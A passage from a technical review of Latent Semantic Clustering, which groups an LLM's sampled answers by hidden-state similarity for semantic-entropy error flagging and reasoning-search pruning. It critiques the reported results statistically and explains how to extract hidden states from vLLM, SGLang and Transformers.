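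The lead over semantic entropy can't be credited to hidden states alone either, because the aggregators also differ. When both aggregators use the trained encoder as the operator, the entropy of eigenvalues scores 0.03 higher than semantic entropy, which is about the size of the hidden states' overall lead. Only the last three rows share an aggregator. In those rows, untrained hidden states score 0.02 lower on text than the untrained encoder and 0.13 lower than the trained one. The 0.13 gap reflects both training and the switch to an outside model, but the 0.02 gap suggests that the switch alone accounts for little of it.

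*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) clusters sampled answers and selects the one nearest the centre of the largest group. It tests this method with both vectors from a much larger encoder, an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, and the final-token states of the answering model. The internal states usually did slightly worse on maths, code and summaries, often by no more than one or two points. The embedding model was already trained to compare texts, so this result again favours such training over access to the answering model's internal states, though by a small margin.

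A more general reason to expect little from internal access is that whether two answers mean the same thing depends on the answers and the context, which another model can also read. Internal states should help more in predicting whether a model will answer a factual question correctly, because that depends on the model's own memory. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting whether a model would answer correctly from either its own hidden states or another model's. On complete test sets, the model's own states gave no consistent advantage. On only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for maths.

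Hidden states are most useful when the output reveals little. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time. A probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. In ordinary generation, ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes did. Sampled answers to an open question are closer to ordinary generation, since each answer states its content in the text.

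## Results in uncertainty estimation and reasoning search

Lee and colleagues tested Latent Semantic Clustering as a way to flag questions that a model probably got wrong and to remove duplicate steps from a search for a solution. In each case, they replaced an existing program's NLI groups with groups made from hidden states.

### Flagging wrong answers

The program computes semantic entropy from the groups, with or without the answers' probabilities. The discrete version, which uses only the number of answers in each group, did better with hidden-state groups than with NLI groups in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The next table gives the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy and of predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the sampled strings and ignores their meaning.

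| Model | Dataset | NLI groups | Hidden-state groups | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | BioASQ | 0.834 | 0.865 | 0.810 |
| | SQuAD | 0.729 | 0.762 | 0.741 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Mistral-7B | BioASQ | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.523 |
| | SQuAD | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.765 |

Lee and colleagues write that their two versions "consistently achieve the highest AUROC scores across all settings". For Llama, the discrete version comes first on all three datasets, though it beats predictive entropy on TriviaQA by only 0.0004. The version that uses probabilities scores slightly below predictive entropy on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The claim is wrong for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the best score is 0.834, from NLI groups combined with answer probabilities, and both hidden-state versions score lower.

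The results have no error bars. Suppose each test had 400 questions, half of them answered correctly, and the errors in the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8. Llama's gains over NLI groups would then be 2.6 standard errors on BioASQ, 2.1 on SQuAD and 0.4 on TriviaQA. Mistral's differences would all be about one standard error or less. The evidence for an improvement therefore comes mostly from Llama on BioASQ and SQuAD. Also, only the hidden-state method had a tuned threshold.

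The prompts ask for an answer "as briefly as possible" and give five examples, most with answers of one to three words. None of the three datasets tests long answers. Short answers have few paraphrases, so there is little need to judge whether they mean the same thing. This may be why ignoring meaning hurts results so little on TriviaQA. With Llama on that dataset, predictive entropy and asking the model whether its own answer is true even achieve higher AUARC than the hidden-state versions, though neither method groups answers by meaning. The printed SQuAD prompt omits the Wikipedia passage that normally accompanies each question, so the model has to answer from memory.

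In one case, Mistral on BioASQ, predictive entropy is barely better than guessing, while the methods that group answers by NLI or by hidden states both score above 0.85. Some feature of Mistral's outputs, perhaps their varying length, must have distorted the string probabilities. Grouping protects against this, but hidden-state groups do so only slightly better than NLI groups.

### Other model sizes and an outside test

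Lee and colleagues repeated the BioASQ test with Llama3.2-1B and Llama3-70B. Hidden-state groups did about as well as NLI groups with the small model and clearly better with the large one, so the method may work better in larger models. But the three model sizes come from two generations of Llama, and the comparison uses a single dataset. The axis of the paper's bar chart starts at 0.77 for the 70B model and 0.83 for the 1B model, so the NLI version probably scored lower with the 70B model, which would leave more room for improvement.

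Hoche and colleagues ran the closest test to an independent replication. The spread of last-layer hidden states beat NLI-based semantic entropy on text questions for every language model, by between 0.06 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.10 (Mistral-7B). The test didn't cover spectral clustering or the middle layer.

The same experiment also tested the average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute because it needs only one answer. This measure scored 0.640 over all 18 combinations of model and dataset, while the hidden states of 20 answers scored 0.637. A single-answer score is therefore a sensible first thing to try for anyone who only wants to flag errors.

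Hidden states have a clearer advantage in speed. Once the model had written its answers, comparing them took 0.01 seconds per question with hidden states and 1.18 seconds with NLI-based semantic entropy.

### Why AUROC is an indirect test of the groups

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. The ten answers about Australia's capital form groups of six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. If one Canberra answer and one Sydney answer are swapped between groups, the sizes don't change and the entropy is still 0.90 nats, but only 11 of the 18 pairs placed together share a meaning. Precision, recall and F1 all fall from 1 to 0.61.

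AUROC discards more information because it depends only on how the questions rank. If a judge split every meaning into two equal halves, recall would drop below one half, but the entropy of every question would rise by the same 0.69 nats, so the ranking would stay the same and so would AUROC.

In practice, counting the groups can detect wrong answers almost as well as computing their entropy. Lee and colleagues used NLI to group Llama's answers to BioASQ questions and measured an AUROC of 0.832 for the number of groups and 0.834 for discrete semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues likewise found that two estimates of the number of meanings flag wrong answers as well as or better than many leading methods. A well-tuned τ could therefore give Latent Semantic Clustering a good AUROC even if k-means put many answers in the wrong groups.

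A score can also improve for reasons unrelated to meaning. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that spurious interactions with response length can bias these comparisons. For example, if the rule for marking answers often rejects long ones, any uncertainty score that rises with length will look better than it is. This matters for hidden states because, according to *KA2L*, they mix length with meaning.

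Chen and colleagues, in *Position*, reproduce a plot showing that the cut-off for counting an answer as correct can also change the ranking of uncertainty methods. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, the usual fixed sampling temperatures give confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers poorly. Lee and colleagues used a fixed temperature of 1.0.

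Chen and colleagues recommend plotting AUROC against each setting and reporting the area under that curve, instead of the AUROC at the best value. For Latent Semantic Clustering, a plot of AUROC against τ would show how much of the gain depends on tuning. The direct comparison with labelled sub-questions is still better evidence of how good the groups are.

### Agreement is not correctness

If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times, a perfect judge puts all ten answers in one group, so the semantic entropy is 0 and doesn't reveal the mistake. A worse judge might split the answers by wording, which would raise the entropy and flag the mistake by accident, but it would also flag many correct answers.

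This objection is the title of a May 2026 position paper by Hoche, Corlay and colleagues, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that sampling-based scores measure how stable an answer is, and that models often repeat their errors with high confidence. A good average AUROC can hide this problem because easy cases, where the model's wrong answers vary, dominate the average.

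One can work out how much repeated errors limit the AUROC. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, and a tie counts as half. If a share *s* of the wrong answers have zero discrete entropy, then

$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{s}{2}$$

If 30 per cent of a model's errors are repeated in every sample, even perfect grouping can't raise the AUROC above 0.85. By the same formula, Llama's 0.865 on BioASQ means that at most 27 per cent of its wrong answers came with samples that all fell into one hidden-state group. On TriviaQA the limit is 43 per cent, so repeated errors could explain much of what the method misses there.

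Defenders of semantic entropy reply that it was never meant to catch errors that repeat across samples. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect confabulations, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines as "arbitrary and incorrect generations". An arbitrary error changes from sample to sample, so disagreement between samples is a sensible sign of it. This reply describes the method's purpose fairly, but the usual tests count every wrong answer, including the repeated ones, so a published AUROC doesn't measure how well the method detects confabulations alone.

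Chen and colleagues also consider a Bayesian defence, in which uncertainty describes the model's beliefs. On this view, a score that shows high confidence in a false belief is working correctly. They answer that such a score is useful for research but may be useless as a safeguard. They propose a stricter test that allows false alarms on fewer than 0.1 per cent of correct answers and measures the share of errors the score still catches.

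The objection limits what users can conclude from semantic clusters, but it isn't a reason to group the answers differently. Catching repeated errors requires information from outside the set of samples. Pishehvar and colleagues suggest using token probabilities, since a model may repeat an answer while giving it a low probability.

Another option is to compare a model's answers with those of other models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* finds that when a model's own samples agree, other models of similar size disagree with it more often if the answer is wrong. That method compares the answers as text. A version using hidden states would need one model to process all the answers, because hidden states from different models have different coordinates, which makes their cosine similarity meaningless.

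### Merging equivalent steps in a search

A model can solve a maths problem by proposing several next steps, working out each one and continuing from the most promising. The proposed steps form the branches of a tree. In Lee and colleagues' setup, the model also needs separate calls to answer each sub-question and to judge whether that sub-question is useful.

Duplicates waste these calls. In the problem about Shannon's cookies, three of the four proposed sub-questions ask for the same number. If every set of four contained only two meanings, merging duplicates would reduce a full tree three levels deep from 84 steps to 14. Real searches save less, because they explore only part of the tree.

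Lee and colleagues compared four programs on 400 problems each from GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions:

- Tree-of-Thoughts uses beam search, which keeps the best three partial solutions at each level.
- RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a promising path, extends it and updates the scores of the steps along it.
- Semantic Exploration merges equivalent steps with an NLI model, which receives the steps but not the problem.
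- The new version of Semantic Exploration merges steps with hidden states.

Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy, followed by the number of calls to the language model. The last column compares the two versions of Semantic Exploration.

| Task and model | Tree-of-Thoughts | RAP | Merging by NLI | Merging by hidden states | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama3-8B | 0.79; 104.8 | 0.83; 128.4 | 0.85; 82.6 | 0.86; 81.4 | 1.5% |
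| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 0.61; 122.2 | 0.67; 161.9 | 0.68; 98.8 | 0.67; 84.4 | 14.6% |
| ARC, Llama3-8B | 0.80; 149.6 | 0.81; 197.0 | 0.83; 96.3 | 0.83; 83.0 | 13.9% |
| ARC, Mistral-7B | 0.62; 221.4 | 0.71; 313.2 | 0.71; 155.1 | 0.71; 120.9 | 22.1% |

Lee and colleagues report a saving of 22.58 per cent on ARC, but that figure doesn't appear in their table for either model. The table lists a saving of 22.1 per cent for Mistral and a much smaller one for Llama.

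Merging by NLI already achieves most of the reduction in calls. On ARC with Llama, Semantic Exploration needs 51 per cent fewer calls than RAP when it merges by NLI and 58 per cent fewer when it merges by hidden states. Using hidden states also eliminates the 63 to 122 runs of the NLI model. Accuracy barely changes. A difference of 0.01 is about four problems out of 400, and each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

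The smallest saving, 1.5 per cent of calls, came from the dataset and model used in the direct clustering test. This is puzzling because hidden states found 94 per cent of the equivalent pairs in that test, while the NLI model found only 39 per cent when it was not given the problem. That difference should lead to far more merging and far fewer calls. A large improvement in the groups can therefore have very little effect on the number of calls. One possible reason is that the search runs for up to ten rounds, so merging duplicates early could free later rounds for other branches, which need their own calls.

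A large reduction in calls doesn't prove that the method groups equivalent steps correctly. A program that always merged all four candidates would save the most calls, and its accuracy on easy problems might barely drop. A useful control would merge steps at random, at the same rate as the hidden-state method. If random merging gave the same accuracy, the savings would come mostly from exploring less rather than from recognising equivalent steps.

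### Steps written by reasoning models

Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B are small, older models that solve problems through short sub-questions. Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought. The closest test on these newer models is Dong and colleagues' work on speculative decoding, which used DeepSeek-R1-32B and QwQ-32B as the large models. Ordinary speculative decoding checks the small model's draft token by token, so it can reject a step that means the same as the large model's but is worded differently.

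They compared 20,496 pairs of steps written by the two models from the same starting point to see how often this happens. An NLI model judged 46 per cent of the pairs equivalent. In more than half of those, the token-by-token check rejected at least one token, so about 26 per cent of all pairs were false rejections. The NLI model processed the preceding text along with each step. If that made it judge too many pairs equivalent, as the maths problem did in the GSM8K test, the true share of false rejections is lower.

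Their program, SemanticSpec, accepts or rejects whole steps by meaning. For training, each model writes 20 versions of a step, and the NLI model groups them. If 12 of the 20 share a meaning, each of the 12 gets the label 0.6. These labels train the networks that estimate, from hidden states, how likely each model is to express a drafted step's meaning. If the estimate is *q* for the small model and *p* for the large one, the program accepts the step with probability

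$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right)$$

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.8, it accepts the step three times out of four. Compared with running the large model alone, this made DeepSeek-R1-32B 2.7 times as fast and QwQ-32B 2.1 times as fast, while accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 and 3.9 per cent respectively. The networks also transferred fairly well between subjects. On the AMC23 maths problems, accuracy was 0.892 after training on maths and 0.875 after training on science.

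Hidden states therefore carry information about how common a step's meaning is, even in long chains of reasoning. But Dong and colleagues never compare the hidden states of two steps, so their result doesn't show that cosine similarity would group such steps correctly.

They directly tested how much bad groups matter by randomly moving a share of the training steps into wrong groups and measuring accuracy on AMC23 again. Assigning random probabilities instead of predicted ones gives an accuracy of 0.775.

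| Steps in a wrong group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.892 |
| 10% | 0.866 |
| 30% | 0.717 |
| 50% | 0.700 |

A few grouping errors have little effect on the predictions, but when 30 per cent of the steps are put in the wrong group, the predictions are worse than random ones. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the fall from 0.892 to 0.866 is about one problem. A real judge's errors may also do more harm than random errors, because they tend to recur in the same kinds of steps and could train the network to make a consistent mistake.

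## What access to activations requires, and what works without it

Latent Semantic Clustering needs one vector per answer, the hidden state of the last generated token at one chosen layer. In Llama 3 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries and takes 8 kilobytes at the usual two bytes per entry, so the only real requirement is software that lets the user read the vector.

### Reading hidden states from open-weight models

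Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with software that exposes its internals, such as the Transformers library, a common choice for research. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the library's generation function returns hidden states if the user sets `output_hidden_states` to true. The output covers every layer and every generated token. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector, a 50-token answer produces 13 megabytes of hidden states, of which the method uses 8 kilobytes.

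It is easy to pick the wrong vector from this output. At each step the library runs the model on the newest token and then samples the next one, so the last saved state belongs to the second-to-last token. That is the last visible token if the answer ended with an end-of-sequence token, but the one before it if a length limit cut the answer off. When the library generates ten answers in a batch, it also pads the shorter ones, so a program that takes the last state in every row will compare the states of padding tokens with those of real answer tokens.

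Larger deployments usually run on faster serving software such as vLLM. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes two earlier ways to get hidden states, which were to switch to the slower Transformers library or to patch vLLM's internal code. Version 0.18.0 of vLLM added a built-in feature for extracting them, mainly to help train the small draft models used in speculative decoding.

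The first version of vLLM's extraction feature saved hidden states only for the prompt. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now lists an option, off by default, that adds the generated tokens. The user chooses the layers by number and has to turn off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. The server saves a vector for every token, not just the last. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 megabytes for an 8,000-token sequence, so the server writes the vectors to a file instead of returning them in its reply. One layer of the same model takes up 4.5 megabytes for a 500-token prompt and a 50-token answer.

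SGLang, another serving program, can return hidden states with its responses if the operator enables this when starting the server. It also supports forward hooks, short functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model produces output. A hook on one layer could keep a single vector and discard the rest. Modular's *ReturnHiddenStates* documents an option to return only the final token's states, though users may need to check which layer these come from.

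IBM Research's *vLLM Hook* is a plug-in for reading the internals of models running on vLLM. It can, for example, extract the last token's vector from selected layers. Another IBM example, which uses an 8-billion-parameter model to detect attacks hidden in prompts, gives a rough idea of how much time reading internals adds. A request took 1.060 seconds without detection, 1.072 with the plug-in (about 1 per cent longer) and 1.153 with an extra run of the language model (about 9 per cent longer).

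Commercial interfaces to closed models normally return only text. Some also return the log-probabilities of the generated tokens, which provide the answer probabilities for computing semantic entropy but aren't enough to group the answers. Several providers also sell text embeddings, but these usually come from a separate encoder, so using them is the same as using any other sentence encoder. The provider has the model's weights, so it could group the answers on its own servers and return only the group labels.

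Latent Self-Consistency uses trained summary tokens, which are new input vectors, so the user must be able to feed vectors into the model as well as read its hidden states.

### Computing the states afterwards

A user who didn't save the hidden states can recover them, apart from rounding differences, by running the same model over the same prompt and answer. In their shared-ending test, for example, Hoche and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once over each question followed by a finished answer, then read the last token's hidden state.

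The random choices in sampling affect later hidden states only through the tokens they produce. Reading the hidden states during generation therefore adds no information beyond what a second run over the prompt and finished answers would give. It only saves that run, which is fairly quick because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. With a 500-token prompt and ten answers of 50 tokens each, the second run covers 1,000 tokens if the software processes the prompt once and reuses the result, or 5,500 if it reprocesses the prompt for each answer.

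The first version of vLLM's feature was therefore enough for clustering. A user could submit the original prompt and the finished answer together as a new prompt and read the hidden state at its last token.

Several things have to match for the vectors to be the same:

- The context must be complete, including the system prompt, the worked examples and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer.
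- The tokens must be identical. A model can write a word as two pieces that the tokenizer would normally join, so it is safer to store token numbers than text.
- The weights must be the same version at the same numerical precision. A compressed copy of a model computes slightly different vectors.

Rounding should rarely matter. Suppose it moves each vector by 1 per cent of its length in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, this leaves the dot product of two vectors almost unchanged and multiplies each length by √(1 + 0.01²), so a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.9499. That would change the number of groups only if an eigenvalue were extremely close to the threshold.

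Differences between programs can be larger or more systematic. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the hidden states of Transformers and vLLM can cause bugs. vLLM returns the last layer's output without applying the model's final normalization, so a threshold tuned on normalized vectors may not work for its vectors. The simplest precaution is to compute all the vectors with the same program and settings. SGLang also has a deterministic mode, which uses operations whose results don't depend on which other requests the server is processing.

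A company that logs its prompts and token IDs and keeps the model's weights can recompute the hidden states months later and use them to group old answers. Customers who reach an open-weight model through a text-only service can also download the model and process the answers themselves. The hidden states they compute may differ from the service's, though, if it runs a compressed version or adds instructions they can't see.

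### Time and memory

The next table compares the time and memory different judges need after the answers have been generated. Lee and colleagues timed judges on sets of sub-questions with the maths problem included, and Hoche and colleagues timed them on 20 answers per question. The memory figures come from Lee and colleagues.

| Judge | Sub-questions (s) | 20 answers (s) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
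| Saved hidden states | 0.007 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.02 to 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.1 to 18.1 |
| NLI model | 0.145 | 1.11 to 1.23 | 1.5 |

Using hidden states is about 20 times as fast as using the NLI model in the first test and over 100 times as fast in the second. The gap widens because comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 NLI runs for four answers but 380 for twenty. Switching from the NLI model to an encoder also avoids these runs, and that alone gives most of the speed-up.

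These ratios exclude the time needed to sample the answers. In Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark, where sampling took nearly all the time, EigenScore was only about 2 per cent faster than semantic entropy.

The saving grows with the number of answers, because sampling time rises in proportion to that number while the number of pairs rises with roughly its square. If each answer takes 0.87 seconds to sample, as in the benchmark, and each NLI run takes 0.0031 seconds, as reported by Hoche and colleagues, comparing every pair would take roughly 6 per cent of the total time for 20 answers and 26 per cent for 100. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different models and perhaps different hardware. The NLI model's share would be larger on a server that generates many answers in parallel.

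The NLI model takes up little of the time in a search through reasoning steps, too. Lee and colleagues' search ran it at most 122 times per problem, which takes just over a second at the speed they measured. Using hidden states also reduced calls to Mistral-7B by 34 per problem on the ARC science questions. If each call takes half a second, that saves 17 seconds, far more than removing the NLI model does.

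Memory can be a better reason to avoid a separate judge. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an NLI model adds nearly a tenth to that. The largest encoder in the test needs more memory than the language model.

A trained encoder also requires some one-off work. For Hoche and colleagues, most of this work was probably sampling and marking the training answers, because the training itself took at most 30 passes over 1,720 questions.

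### Substitutes for closed models

If the model's weights aren't available, an open model can process the prompt and answers to provide substitute hidden states. Judging by Lee and colleagues' maths test, this lowers F1 by about 0.04 with Mistral-7B and 0.06 with the much smaller Llama3.2-1B.

Mistral-7B had almost the same precision as the original model's states but lower recall, so it missed more matches without making more wrong merges. Missed matches mostly waste computation in a search, but they inflate semantic entropy.

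The estimated loss could be too high, because Lee and colleagues don't report tuning a threshold for the other models in this test, and tuning might improve those models' scores. It could also be too low, because the sub-questions came from school maths and an 8-billion-parameter model. A small open model may not understand a much stronger model's answers to a hard technical question well enough to tell whether two of them agree. The open model also can't use instructions or reasoning that the closed model's provider doesn't reveal.

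A trained encoder is easier to run, and the evidence that it works across models is stronger. Hoche and colleagues trained theirs only on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and used it on six other models with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Average AUROC for semantic entropy rose for all six, for example from 0.638 to 0.770 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.515 to 0.767 for Phi-3.5-mini. The encoder reads only the question and answer, so it would work the same way on text from a closed model. The choice of starting encoder made little difference, as six of them scored between 0.750 and 0.759 after the same training. But all the tests used questions with factual answers, so they provide little evidence about reasoning steps, code or long explanations.

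Encoders without this training can also be good enough when answers are short. Raveendran and colleagues asked for brief answers, and their encoder-based entropy had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset they tested. Many of the gains over NLI were small, such as 0.801 against 0.784 for LLaMA-2-7B on TriviaQA, where the reported standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.03. Their score weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. A text-only interface doesn't provide these, but the number of answers in each group can be used instead.

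The third substitute is to ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. This is the most direct option, since Lee and colleagues' F1 scores measure agreement with such a judge, Llama3-70B. It can also take a lot of computation. If each comparison needs a 350-token prompt, judging all 45 pairs of ten answers means processing 15,750 tokens, although the answers may contain only 500. Asking the judge to sort all ten answers by meaning in a single prompt takes under 1,000 tokens. It also guarantees consistent groups, whereas separate verdicts can contradict each other.

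For a closed model, the choice of method depends mainly on the kind of answer. String matching is enough when a program can extract a final number or option. A trained encoder suits factual questions, especially in large numbers. When equivalence depends on a long problem or earlier reasoning, an open model or a language-model judge is a better choice, because sentence encoders did worse in the maths test when they received the whole problem.

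### What to redo when the model changes

The layer and threshold have to be chosen again for each new model, because layers at the same relative depth can behave differently and the typical cosine similarity between unrelated texts varies widely from model to model. Lee and colleagues don't test whether one setting works for several models.

Raveendran and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning alone may change the best threshold. Their threshold, the maximum distance within a group, averaged 0.13 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.23 for its chat version. The same encoder produced the vectors in both cases, so the difference must come from the answers or from noise in tuning the threshold. With the model's own hidden states, fine-tuning changes both the answers and how the model represents them.

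A separate encoder or open model avoids the second problem because it doesn't change when the answering model is replaced. Hoche and colleagues' fixed threshold worked for all six models, though it wasn't the best value. A fixed judge is particularly useful for closed models, which providers can update without customers knowing.

Retuning for a new model takes less work with a stored set of answers that people have sorted by meaning. The labels remain valid because whether two answers to a question are equivalent doesn't depend on which model wrote them. Retuning then involves running the new model on the old answers and choosing a layer and threshold that match the existing groups. Tuning for AUROC takes more work, because the new model has to answer the questions itself and someone has to mark its answers.

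The same layer number can also refer to different layers in different programs. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and vLLM uses number 36 for the output of the last one, so number 18 is halfway. A program that numbers layers from 0 would call that halfway layer 17. With Transformers, the numbering can be checked by counting the vectors returned for one token. If a 36-layer model returns 37 vectors, the first is the input vector.

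Hidden states from different models can't be compared, but the software may not raise an error. Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B both use vectors with 4,096 entries, so a program will compute a cosine between them even though the result is meaningless. The same problem arises when a company compares saved vectors from one version of a model with vectors from the next.
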